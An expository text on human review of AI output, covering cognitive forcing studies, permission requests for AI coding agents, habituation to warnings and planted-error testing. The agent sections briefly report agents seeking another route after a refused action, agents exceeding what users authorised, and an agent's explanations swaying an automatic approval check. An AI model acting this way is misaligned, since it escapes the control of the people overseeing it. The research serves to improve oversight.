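A warning lets reviewers decide whether to check. Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes them think before they can accept an AI answer. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, or a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative. In the usual version for AI review, reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. The insurance reviewer would read the customer's question, look up the policy and type "fourteen days" before the draft letter appeared.

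In theory, judging first should work well. The physician has to consult the evidence to answer, which puts her on the central route, and there is no AI answer on the screen to anchor her.

### Three forcing steps in a nutrition task

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the first strong test of the idea with AI advice. They suspected that people rarely analyse each explanation an AI gives and instead form a general view of whether it is competent. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with one low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. When it was wrong, it suggested replacing an ingredient that contained little carbohydrate instead of the main source.

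The study tested three forcing designs. In one, participants answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, a longer version of the forced pauses discussed earlier. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and another condition had no AI. Each participant worked under two designs.

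| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole replacement right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Cognitive forcing cut overreliance on the AI when choosing an ingredient from 64 to 48 percent, but people without AI still found the right ingredient nearly twice as often on the same meals.

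Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy over all meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, about 72 percent of people chose the correct ingredient under the ordinary designs and 67 percent under the forcing designs. The gap between accepting right and wrong suggestions therefore grew from about 8 points to 19, so forced participants were better at telling the two apart. Their overall score hardly changed because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a small loss when it was right offset a large gain when it was wrong.

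The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. People often cite the experiment in support of having reviewers answer first, but it gives no reason to prefer that design to making them wait for the AI's answer or press a button to see it.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). Their average ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system were slightly lower, but not significantly. The evidence of dislike comes mostly from correlations, in which people who trusted and liked a system more did worse when it was wrong. This is partly expected, because people who trust an AI tend to accept its mistakes. One researcher interviewed by Communications of the ACM expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate such steps, but expects users to abandon consumer products and routine tools that require them.

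### Need for cognition

Buçinca and colleagues also split their participants at the median for need for cognition, using four questionnaire items. They concluded that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy thinking. Overreliance on the choice of ingredient fell from 77 to 57 percent among those people and from 50 to 37 percent among the others, but the second drop was not significant.

The difference between the groups is smaller than this sounds. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who found the right ingredient from 8 to 29 percent among those high in need for cognition and from 9 to 26 percent among those low in it. Both gains were significant. Only the high group improved significantly on the whole replacement, but a significant result in just one group doesn't show that the groups differ, and the published analysis doesn't test this directly.

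People who enjoy thinking also followed the AI's wrong suggestions more often under both kinds of design. The others made more mistakes of their own, which left fewer cases where they could make the AI's mistake instead. Those who gained most from the forcing designs liked them less than the ordinary ones, while the others showed no such preference.

Later work mostly repeats the finding that such people benefit more from demanding designs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites evidence that they also benefit more when an AI gives an explanation without a recommendation.

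### Heart sounds and a failing AI

The nutrition experiment used laypeople and an AI that was equally unreliable throughout. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the same step on people with medical training, with an AI that got steadily worse.

The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians. They listened through headphones to 40 recorded heart sounds, watched a visual display of each, and classified it as normal or abnormal. Half the sounds in each block of ten were abnormal. Participants read that the AI had been 96 percent accurate when its developers validated it. But the researchers had set its recommendations by hand, so that nine were correct in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and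 none in the fourth.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation and then heard the sound. The other half heard the sound, classified it and rated their confidence before seeing the recommendation. They could replay the sound as often as they liked before giving a final answer.

Final accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Judging first didn't help overall, and in the last block participants who judged first scored 52 percent, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's recommendation first. The AI was wrong about every sound in that block, and there were only two possible answers, so every wrong final answer matched the AI's. The final answers of participants who judged first therefore agreed with the AI on 48 percent of the sounds, compared with 35 percent for the others.

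Participants would have made some of these mistakes anyway. But their first judgments, made without AI, stayed about equally accurate in all four blocks, and from the second block onwards they were more accurate than the answers participants gave with the AI's help. In the first block, participants relied on the AI too little, scoring 81 percent when it was right 90 percent of the time.

Afterwards, only six people (12.5 percent) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5 percent said they had noticed a decline. Although the AI had just been wrong ten times in a row, average trust in it fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, so people were still neutral about it.

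People in the group that judged first became less confident in their first judgments, although those judgments were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants responded to disagreement by doubting themselves. They point out that confidence in first judgments had dropped significantly by the third block and trust only by the fourth, but this compares two significance tests on different scales.

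### Weighing the two judgments

This result doesn't fit well with the simple version of the two-route account, in which reviewers go wrong because they don't think about the evidence. These participants had thought about it, since their first judgments depended on the content of the recordings, which is the test for the central route. Many of those judgments were right. The participants went wrong in the next step, when they had to weigh their own judgments against the AI's and gave up some of the correct ones.

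Giving way can be sensible. In an invented example, a physician classifies 75 percent of heart sounds correctly on her own, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the odds that it is the AI are

(AI's accuracy × her error rate) / (AI's error rate × her accuracy)

If the AI has its advertised accuracy of 96 percent, the odds that it is right when the physician disagrees with it are (0.96 × 0.25) / (0.04 × 0.75), or 8 to 1, so she should nearly always accept its answer. At the accuracy the AI actually had in the later blocks, she should nearly always keep her own.

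| AI's accuracy | Chance that the AI is right when they disagree | Disagreements expected in ten sounds |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 89% | 2.7 |
| 90% (first block) | 75% | 3.0 |
| 60% (second block) | 33% | 4.5 |
| 50% (third block) | 25% | 5.0 |
| 0% (fourth block) | 0% | 7.5 |

A participant who believed the advertised figure could therefore reason carefully and still discard correct answers. The last column shows that she would disagree with the AI more often as it got worse, which might have changed her mind. People who judged first could compare their own answer with the AI's in every trial, yet they were no more likely than the others to report the decline. Disagreements are hard to count while listening for murmurs, and they don't show who was wrong. The published procedure doesn't mention any feedback on whether a classification was correct.

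The experiment doesn't show whether participants treated the AI's recommendation as a simple cue or as strong evidence from a well-tested source. The recommendation may also have changed what they heard on the replay, much as the source influenced people's thoughts in the answering machine experiment. Participants rated their own skill with a stethoscope at only 3 out of 5, so many of the sounds may well have been ambiguous to them. The order of events may also have mattered. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation first always heard the sound just before they decided, while the others saw the recommendation last unless they chose to replay the sound.

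### How far the heart-sound result goes

The evidence that judging first reduced accuracy is much weaker than the evidence that it didn't help. The groups' accuracy changed differently over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but each group had only 24 people, whose scores varied widely. The 12.5-point difference in the last block has a 95 percent interval of roughly −2 to 27, based on the published averages and standard deviations, so it could be zero.

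The outcome may also have depended on the advertised accuracy. A physician who had read that the AI was 60 percent accurate might have kept her first judgment. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the task could have contributed to the changes.

In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture made from a different recording, as an extra sign that the system had broken. This makes it impossible to tell how much of the drop in accuracy came from the wrong recommendations and how much from the mismatched pictures. The mismatch probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because it was also present during the first judgments, which did not become significantly less accurate.

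Few real systems fall from 90 percent accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and physicians normally know more about a patient than age group and sex. The extra information might help them stick to their own judgments, although Schlicker and colleagues expect that fatigue and competing demands would make oversight harder in a clinic.

### Mock trials

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found much the same pattern with a different task in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They based their experiments on RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials see its assessment and then confirm or change it, and they reportedly disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time. The researchers wanted to know whether people would do better if they had to commit to an opinion before seeing the AI's answer.

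In the first experiment, 150 people read three criminal cases with witness statements and judged whether each defendant's probability of guilt was high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also assessed each case, and its assessment of the third contradicted the statements. Some people gave their own judgment before confirming or changing the AI's assessment, and the others gave theirs afterward. The table shows how many people gave the answer the statements supported in the third case, where the AI was wrong.

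| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Personal judgment | 66% | 37% |
| Answer after confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43% | 34% |

People who hadn't yet seen the AI's mistake judged the case far better than those who had. Once they saw it, their advantage shrank to 9 points, which was not significant. Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended with the AI's answer, while 32 ended with the right one. The other 32 settled on "medium", a compromise that may feel independent to the reviewer but is still wrong.

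In the second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases using statements that pointed clearly to guilt or innocence. First judgments were again more accurate when people made them before seeing a wrong assessment. After seeing the AI's assessments, 31 percent of those who had judged first correctly judged all three cases the AI got wrong, compared with 30 percent of the others. No accuracy figure was advertised for this AI, so the 96 percent advertised in the heart-sound experiment can't be the only reason people defer to AI.

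In the first experiment, 63 percent of the people who saw the AI's advice first correctly judged both cases where the AI was right, compared with 35 percent of those who judged unaided. That difference disappeared in the second experiment, where the cases were easier.

Agudo and colleagues suggest that people make the decision and AI give a second opinion, with a third person or a committee examining disagreements. They didn't test this, but it addresses the step that failed, because the person who made the first judgment would no longer have to resolve her own disagreements with the AI.

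### Biased advice and partial answers

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that forcing also failed in an experiment on psychiatric emergencies by Vejandla and colleagues. The 373 participants made decisions about the risk of violence with recommendations from a biased AI. Three forcing designs did not reduce the effect of the bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition. It isn't clear from this second-hand account how large a benefit the experiment could have missed.

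An earlier experiment on similar emergencies had more success by changing what the AI told people. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose police help more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of AI only attached a descriptive flag to the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. A flag leaves the reviewer to draw her own conclusion, without an AI recommendation to weigh against it.

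Another way to make people think is to give them only part of an explanation. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with none, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that full explanations reduced it further. This fits the earlier evidence on the effort of checking, since a full explanation presumably makes a proposed path quicker to test.

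Poonsiriwong and colleagues also tested forcing in chatbot conversations that contained manipulative suggestions, such as steering people towards a brand. People followed 72 percent of the suggestions when there was no warning, 54 percent when a warning appeared at the right moment, and 63 percent when they also had to write a reply to the warning. Only the warning without a reply reduced the rate significantly compared with no warning. The two warning conditions did not differ significantly, but with 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm from the written reply.

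### Experience

Evidence from radiology suggests that experts are somewhat better at standing by a correct first judgment, although most of it comes from experiments that didn't require participants to make a judgment before seeing the AI's answer. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were correct about 20 percent of the time, the moderately experienced about 25 percent and the very experienced about 46 percent.

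*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readings with and without AI. When the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there, inexperienced readers' ratings of "unremarkable" fell from 63 to 23 percent. Moderately experienced readers' fell from 60 to 47 percent, and very experienced readers' stayed at 63 percent. There were only nine readers, so this doesn't show that experts are immune. In the heart-sound experiment, experience made no difference, though only 11 participants had much experience.

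Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reviews the medical evidence and cautions that harm from relying on AI has so far appeared only in single studies or studies with limited designs. He recommends forming a hypothesis before consulting the system, treating its output as one piece of evidence, and checking any disagreement. The experiments on judging before seeing the AI's answer built in only the first step and left the other two to the participants.

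*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of radiology residents, shows why the last step matters. After an initial reading, the residents reassessed mammograms with AI and gave reasons for any changes. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A record of the final ratings would not distinguish changes made by checking the image from those made by deferring to the AI.

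### Where a first judgment is worth the time

Recording a judgment first should help most when reviewers would otherwise not look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another mammography study, which tracked readers' eye movements. When the AI missed a cancer, readers' sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 percent, and they looked at the cancer less often and for less time. Readers who have to search the whole image before seeing any AI marks can't skip an area because the AI left it unmarked, though the study didn't test a forcing step like this.

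The task should also offer a way to settle disagreements. A physician with only a recording can listen again, but she can't find out who was right. An insurance reviewer who has typed "fourteen days" and then sees "thirty days" in the draft can check clause 14.2. The workflow should require her to check it and record the words that settled the question, instead of asking whether she wants to change her answer. If no document can settle it, a second person should judge the case without seeing either answer.

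The judgment also has to be short. Typing one time limit takes a few seconds once the reviewer has found the clause, but writing her own version of a four-paragraph letter would defeat most of the purpose of having an AI draft it. Reviewers of an AI agent's plans have the same problem on a larger scale.

Reviewers need to be reasonably good at the task without help. A reviewer who is right only 55 percent of the time on her own can't tell whether she or the AI is wrong when they disagree, and she should usually defer to any decent system. She needs training or better access to the evidence before a forcing step can help her much.

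The AI's error rate determines whether the step is worthwhile. In the nutrition experiment, forcing raised accuracy by about 19 points when the AI's suggestion was wrong and apparently lowered it by about 5 points when the suggestion was right. If those figures held at other error rates, forcing would raise overall accuracy only when more than 5 / (5 + 19), or about 21 percent, of the suggestions were wrong. If letting an error through did five times as much harm as losing a right answer, the threshold would fall to 5 / (5 + 95), or 5 percent. These thresholds are rough because the 5-point loss is an estimate from rounded averages, but they suggest that the step is hard to justify for routine letters from a system that is right 99 times out of 100, unless a mistake would be very harmful.

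Reviewers should also know the AI's recent error rate on their own kind of case, since the developer's validation figure may be out of date. First judgments help keep the error rate current because they are the only record that the AI's answer to the same case hasn't influenced. In the invented example above, the physician would disagree with the AI in about 27 of 100 cases if it were as accurate as advertised, and in about 45 if its accuracy dropped to 60 percent. She might not notice the change, but software that counted the disagreements would detect it, and someone could then examine a sample to see whether the AI or the physician had got worse.

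## Approving the plans and actions of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Many agents ask a person for permission before taking some of these actions. The reviewer must judge each of these actions before it happens, perhaps dozens of times a day and often in the middle of other work.

### Permission requests in Claude Code

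In its original default mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before writing to any file or running any shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The user could approve the request, refuse it or choose "don't ask again". These requests made it impractical to start a long task and walk away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal, so the user may soon have a new request to read.

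Users approve nearly everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports an approval rate of 93 percent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 percent.

Many users also switch the requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but people also interrupt because the agent is slow or because they want to do the next step themselves. Users who reached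 750 sessions and those who gave up earlier may also have differed from the start.

### What an approval rate can show

A reviewer who approves 97 percent of an agent's requests is not necessarily careless, because most requests are probably sound. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 should be refused. A perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. A reviewer who approves 97 percent may have refused all 10 bad requests and 20 good ones, or 30 good requests and no bad ones.

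Telling these reviewers apart requires seeing how they respond to requests that are known to be bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the altered request did no harm. The testers refused only 13.6 percent of these commands, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 percent of them.

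The testers worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing a product it wanted to promote. Anthropic doesn't report how many ordinary requests the testers refused. If they refused 3 percent, as Claude Code users do, their approval rate was only about 11 percentage points higher for ordinary commands than for dangerous ones. That gap is close to the 10 points for the careless Reviewer A in the earlier example.

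Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than single actions. That may be true, but a user can also reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach, and changing course is easy before the work has begun. The rejection rate for plans is therefore no better a measure of careful review than the approval rate for actions.

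### Habituation to repeated warnings

The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. People who click quickly get through more requests, which may explain some of the drop. But habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, would also produce a drop.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, observed habituation by scanning the brains and tracking the eyes of 15 people on five consecutive days. Each day, participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the rest appeared in four versions, with an added symbol, a red background, a shaking movement or a zoom.

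Activity in visual areas of the brain fell as the warnings repeated. The average number of fixations, or points where the eyes came to rest, fell from 9.1 per viewing on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition reduced fixations by about 0.31 for an unchanging warning and about 0.20 for a changing one. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to prevent a decline over the week.

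In a second experiment, people installed apps on their mobile devices over three weeks and saw about five permission warnings a day. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance changed. According to *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018), such changes led people to heed warnings 20 percent more of the time.

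Habituation can begin almost at once. An earlier brain-scan study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that visual processing dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. Habituation can also spread to warnings a person has never seen. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) found that people who were used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning that appeared only once. The effect depended on how similar the two looked and felt, and tiredness didn't explain it.

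This is a serious problem for agents that use the same box to request permission for a routine test and for deleting a database. In three later experiments, also published under the title *The Fog of Warnings*, warnings were more resistant to this carry-over when they looked different or required a different response. Risky requests should therefore look different from routine ones. They also need to stay rare, or people will presumably get used to them too. But a different appearance only attracts attention, and the reviewer still needs to find out whether the command is safe.

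### Questions about an agent's plan

When reviewers assess a plan, they make one larger decision instead of many small ones. Few have time to write their own plan first, but they can answer questions about the AI's plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps of this kind.

The 214 online participants each completed five writing tasks, including analysing product reviews, reorganising the minutes of a council meeting and summarising a news article. For each task they saw a plan of four to six steps and a draft based on it, both generated by GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the output was, did the forcing step, rated the output again and wrote feedback for the AI.

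| Group | People | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 60 | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Choose at least one step of the plan and identify what the AI had assumed |
| What if | 50 | Choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed |
| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions question, then the what-if question |

People who answered the assumptions question overrelied on the AI least, and the what-if group overrelied most (p = 0.008 for the difference). Overreliance was judged by whether a person's feedback accepted a faulty output. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so this comparison doesn't show that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing. The test also seems to have treated each person's three judgments of faulty plans as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

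A further analysis, which accounted for repeated judgments by the same person, appears to contradict the ranking. It puts accuracy at 33 percent for the assumptions group, 42 percent for the group given both questions, 52 percent for the control group and 58 percent for the what-if group. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe it as consistent with their main result. The analysis most likely counted mistakes rather than correct judgments, because it also reverses the finding that people did worse on tasks with errors. If so, the assumptions group did make the fewest mistakes, but the ranking is provisional until the researchers clarify this.

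The researchers treated a changed readiness rating as a sign that people had reconsidered their trust in the output. Ratings changed most often in the assumptions group. The difference from the control group was statistically significant, but not after the analysis accounted for differences between people.

All four groups reported similar overall effort. People found the assumptions question less mentally demanding than the two questions together, but they rated the combination as more helpful than either question alone. The combination didn't significantly reduce overreliance, so the helpfulness ratings are a poor guide to which design to use.

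Interviews with another 12 people suggest how the questions might help. Only four read the plan before the draft. Both questions led people to look at steps they had skipped and return to the source material. One person realised that a step assumed information the source didn't contain. Similarly, the plan of an AI agent handling an insurance cancellation might include the step "apply the standard cancellation period". A reviewer who asks what this assumes may notice that the customer doesn't have a standard policy.

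However, the participants saw a finished draft beside each plan. Someone who approves a plan before the work starts has less information to judge it by, and errors in a writing task may be easier or harder to find than errors in a plan to change a database.

### Summaries, actions and consequences

When an agent asks to act, the reviewer often reads a short description, which the agent may have written, instead of the action itself. A description like "Send the report to the auditor" sounds orderly and complete, which can act as a peripheral cue and lead the reviewer to approve the action without reading the report.

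*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests what else the reviewer should see. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which contains raw invoice rows from an earlier step. The recipient and file name look right, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier step and the original instruction.

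Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four screens. Half the requests would have broken the user's instructions.

| | Short description | Exact action | Exact action, user's instructions and log of events | Same facts, with the consequence stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
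| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload rating | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

The gap between the two approval rates grew from 37 percentage points with the short description to 62 with the consequence stated, so reviewers became better at telling the requests apart as well as stricter. Most of the improvement came from showing them more facts. The last two screens contained the same facts, but the final one added a statement connecting them, which said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. After statistical adjustment, the added statement lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It may have made no difference to safety, but reviewers decided about five seconds faster.

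A stated consequence is also a summary, so it has to come from a reliable record. Hossain and colleagues generate theirs with software that logs what the agent does, without relying on the agent's own account. In a separate test, this software missed about 11 percent of violations. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to a statement that was reassuring but wrong.

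Anthropic took a similar precaution with the software that approves actions automatically. The software receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. When Anthropic added both, the software did worse on a set of actions that exceeded what users had authorised. Anthropic suspects that the agent's framing can influence the verdict. This evidence concerns software, but the MIT Solve evaluators were also swayed by an AI's reasons, so it seems sensible to show human reviewers the recorded action before the agent's explanation.

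Seeing the exact action doesn't always tell a reviewer what it will do. An edit to a letter is easy to read, but a command may mean little even to a programmer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For a command, the screen should show which files will change and how.

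It could also show whether the user can undo the change, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests. An easy way to undo an action lowers L, the loss from a wrong approval, in the earlier inequality p × L > c. The reviewer can then reasonably spend less time on that action and save her effort for permanent ones.

### Fewer and weightier requests

Better approval screens take longer to review. Suppose 1,000 requests include 10 unsafe ones and the rates in the table hold. Replacing the short description with a stated consequence would reduce unsafe approvals from about 5.5 to 2.4, but it would add nearly five hours of review and raise refusals of legitimate requests from about 83 to 140. The added time and refusals are a lot to accept for every request, but may be well worth it for a few.

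Claude Code's auto mode reduces the number of approval requests by sorting actions by risk. The agent can read and search files without approval. It can also edit files within the project, where the user can inspect the changes later. Most other actions go to an automatic check, and the user takes over if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans since August 2026.

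An organisation could instead ask a person to review only actions that can't be undone. Anthropic found that about 0.8 percent of agents' actions across its customers' own software appeared irreversible, or 8 requests to a reviewer for every 1,000 actions, though its own model made that classification. As with time budgets, this works only if actions are sorted accurately. In the March tests, Anthropic's check let through 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, and blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary ones. Anthropic called the check arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

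Users can also write the rules themselves, but this may protect them less than approving each action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared the two. Among the first 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach. People who were asked about each action still approved 40 percent of the overreaching actions they saw.

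Grouping similar actions into one request saves clicks, but a single careless approval covers the whole group. A batch of forty draft letters may contain forty different time limits to check, so batching suits actions that are alike and easy to undo.

Approving a plan has a different drawback, which is that the agent may depart from it. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than the practitioners expected. In the invoice example, a plan to total the invoices and send the result would have looked fine, and only a later check of the attachment could have caught the raw rows. If reviewers checked every step, they would be asked to approve that attachment, but the request might come after fifty others that looked just like it.

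The insurer could combine plan approval with action approval. A reviewer would approve the agent's plan after naming one assumption behind it, and the agent would then look up the policy and draft the letter without asking for further approval. It would ask again before sending the letter, because a sent letter can't be recalled. That request should look different from any other on the reviewer's screen and show the thirty-day limit next to the text of clause 14.2.

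## Planted errors: lessons from airport X-ray screening

An organisation can measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch, which an approval rate doesn't show, by putting known mistakes called planted errors into the review queue. Anthropic's altered permission requests were a test of this kind. Organisations also plant errors to keep reviewers checking. Airport security has used the method since the 1990s, and its experience shows what planted errors can measure and how they can go wrong.

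### How threat image projection works

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons and explosives, which hardly any bags contain. Threat image projection (TIP) is software that adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied a European airport where TIP added threats to the images of 2.9 percent of carry-on bags, drawing on about 1,000 threat images for each type of X-ray machine.

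A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and immediately gets a message showing whether the item was fictional. If it was, she examines the image again without it, since the bag could also contain a real weapon. If it wasn't, staff search the bag. A screener who doesn't react to a fictional item within a set time gets a message that she missed it (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

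The software records each screener's hit rate, the share of fictional items she finds. The EU requires extra training for screeners whose rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their rates. US airports must check the rates every month and retrain anyone below a secret target, according to a 2016 report by the government's audit office, the GAO.

The hit rate doesn't account for false alarms. The system at the European airport counted how many ordinary bags screeners stopped, but this wasn't a reliable count of false alarms, because many of those bags contained oversized bottles or laptops that passengers should have taken out. A screener could therefore get a high hit rate by recognising weapons or by stopping many bags.

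### The low-prevalence effect

Airports add fictional weapons partly because people often miss things that are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives these figures and lists later experiments that found the same effect with mammograms, road hazards and other images. Untrained people can miss as many as 40 percent of targets that appear 10 percent of the time or less, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Radiologists and security officers also miss more when targets are rare.

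*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "nothing there" (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the true average shift is probably smaller.

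A shift in readiness alone can explain a large rise in misses. Suppose a screener finds 93 percent of weapons and wrongly stops 7 percent of harmless bags. If she then raises the amount of evidence she needs to press the button by 0.95 standard deviations, she misses 30 percent of weapons and stops fewer than 1 percent of harmless bags. Her d′ is about 3 in both cases.

The shift is partly reasonable. Suppose an insurance reviewer notices an odd phrase that is ten times as common in wrong letters as in right ones. If half the letters are wrong, the odds are 10 to 1 that this one is wrong. If one letter in a hundred is wrong, the odds are 10 to 99, so the letter is probably fine. A reviewer who passes such letters will usually be right, but she will also miss most of the few errors she is there to catch.

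Reviewers of a good AI system are in this position, and its errors become rarer as it improves. However, the evidence comes from people searching images, and reading a letter is different in some ways. The insurance reviewer knows that the time limit is in the second paragraph and that she can check it against clause 14.2. She is more likely to skip the check than to look at the wrong limit without noticing it. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 60 people and concludes that most misses of rare targets happen because attention drifts, an explanation that may apply better to reading.

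### Bursts of frequent targets

Most remedies for the tendency to miss rare targets have failed. Making people wait before they answer did not remove the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, and only one increased detection. The successful remedy added a short burst of images to a long series that rarely contained a target. In the burst, targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they had been right. The burst also led to more false alarms.

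Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether scattered targets work as well as a burst. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Some students also saw a burst of 50 extra displays, half of them with a T. Others saw 50 extra displays, all with a T, scattered at random through the series. Students received feedback only on the extra displays. Both methods improved detection in the ordinary displays about equally, without increasing false alarms.

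Later experiments used two targets, a T and an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, students found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the Os. In the fourth experiment, with 81 students, one letter made up 80 percent of the planted targets. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent, while the rise for the other letter, from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, was not significant. Eye tracking in the third experiment may explain the difference, since planted targets drew students' eyes first to shapes like the letter planted most often but didn't make them examine more of the display. An insurer that plants only wrong time limits may therefore improve reviewers' detection of wrong time limits but not of wrong amounts.

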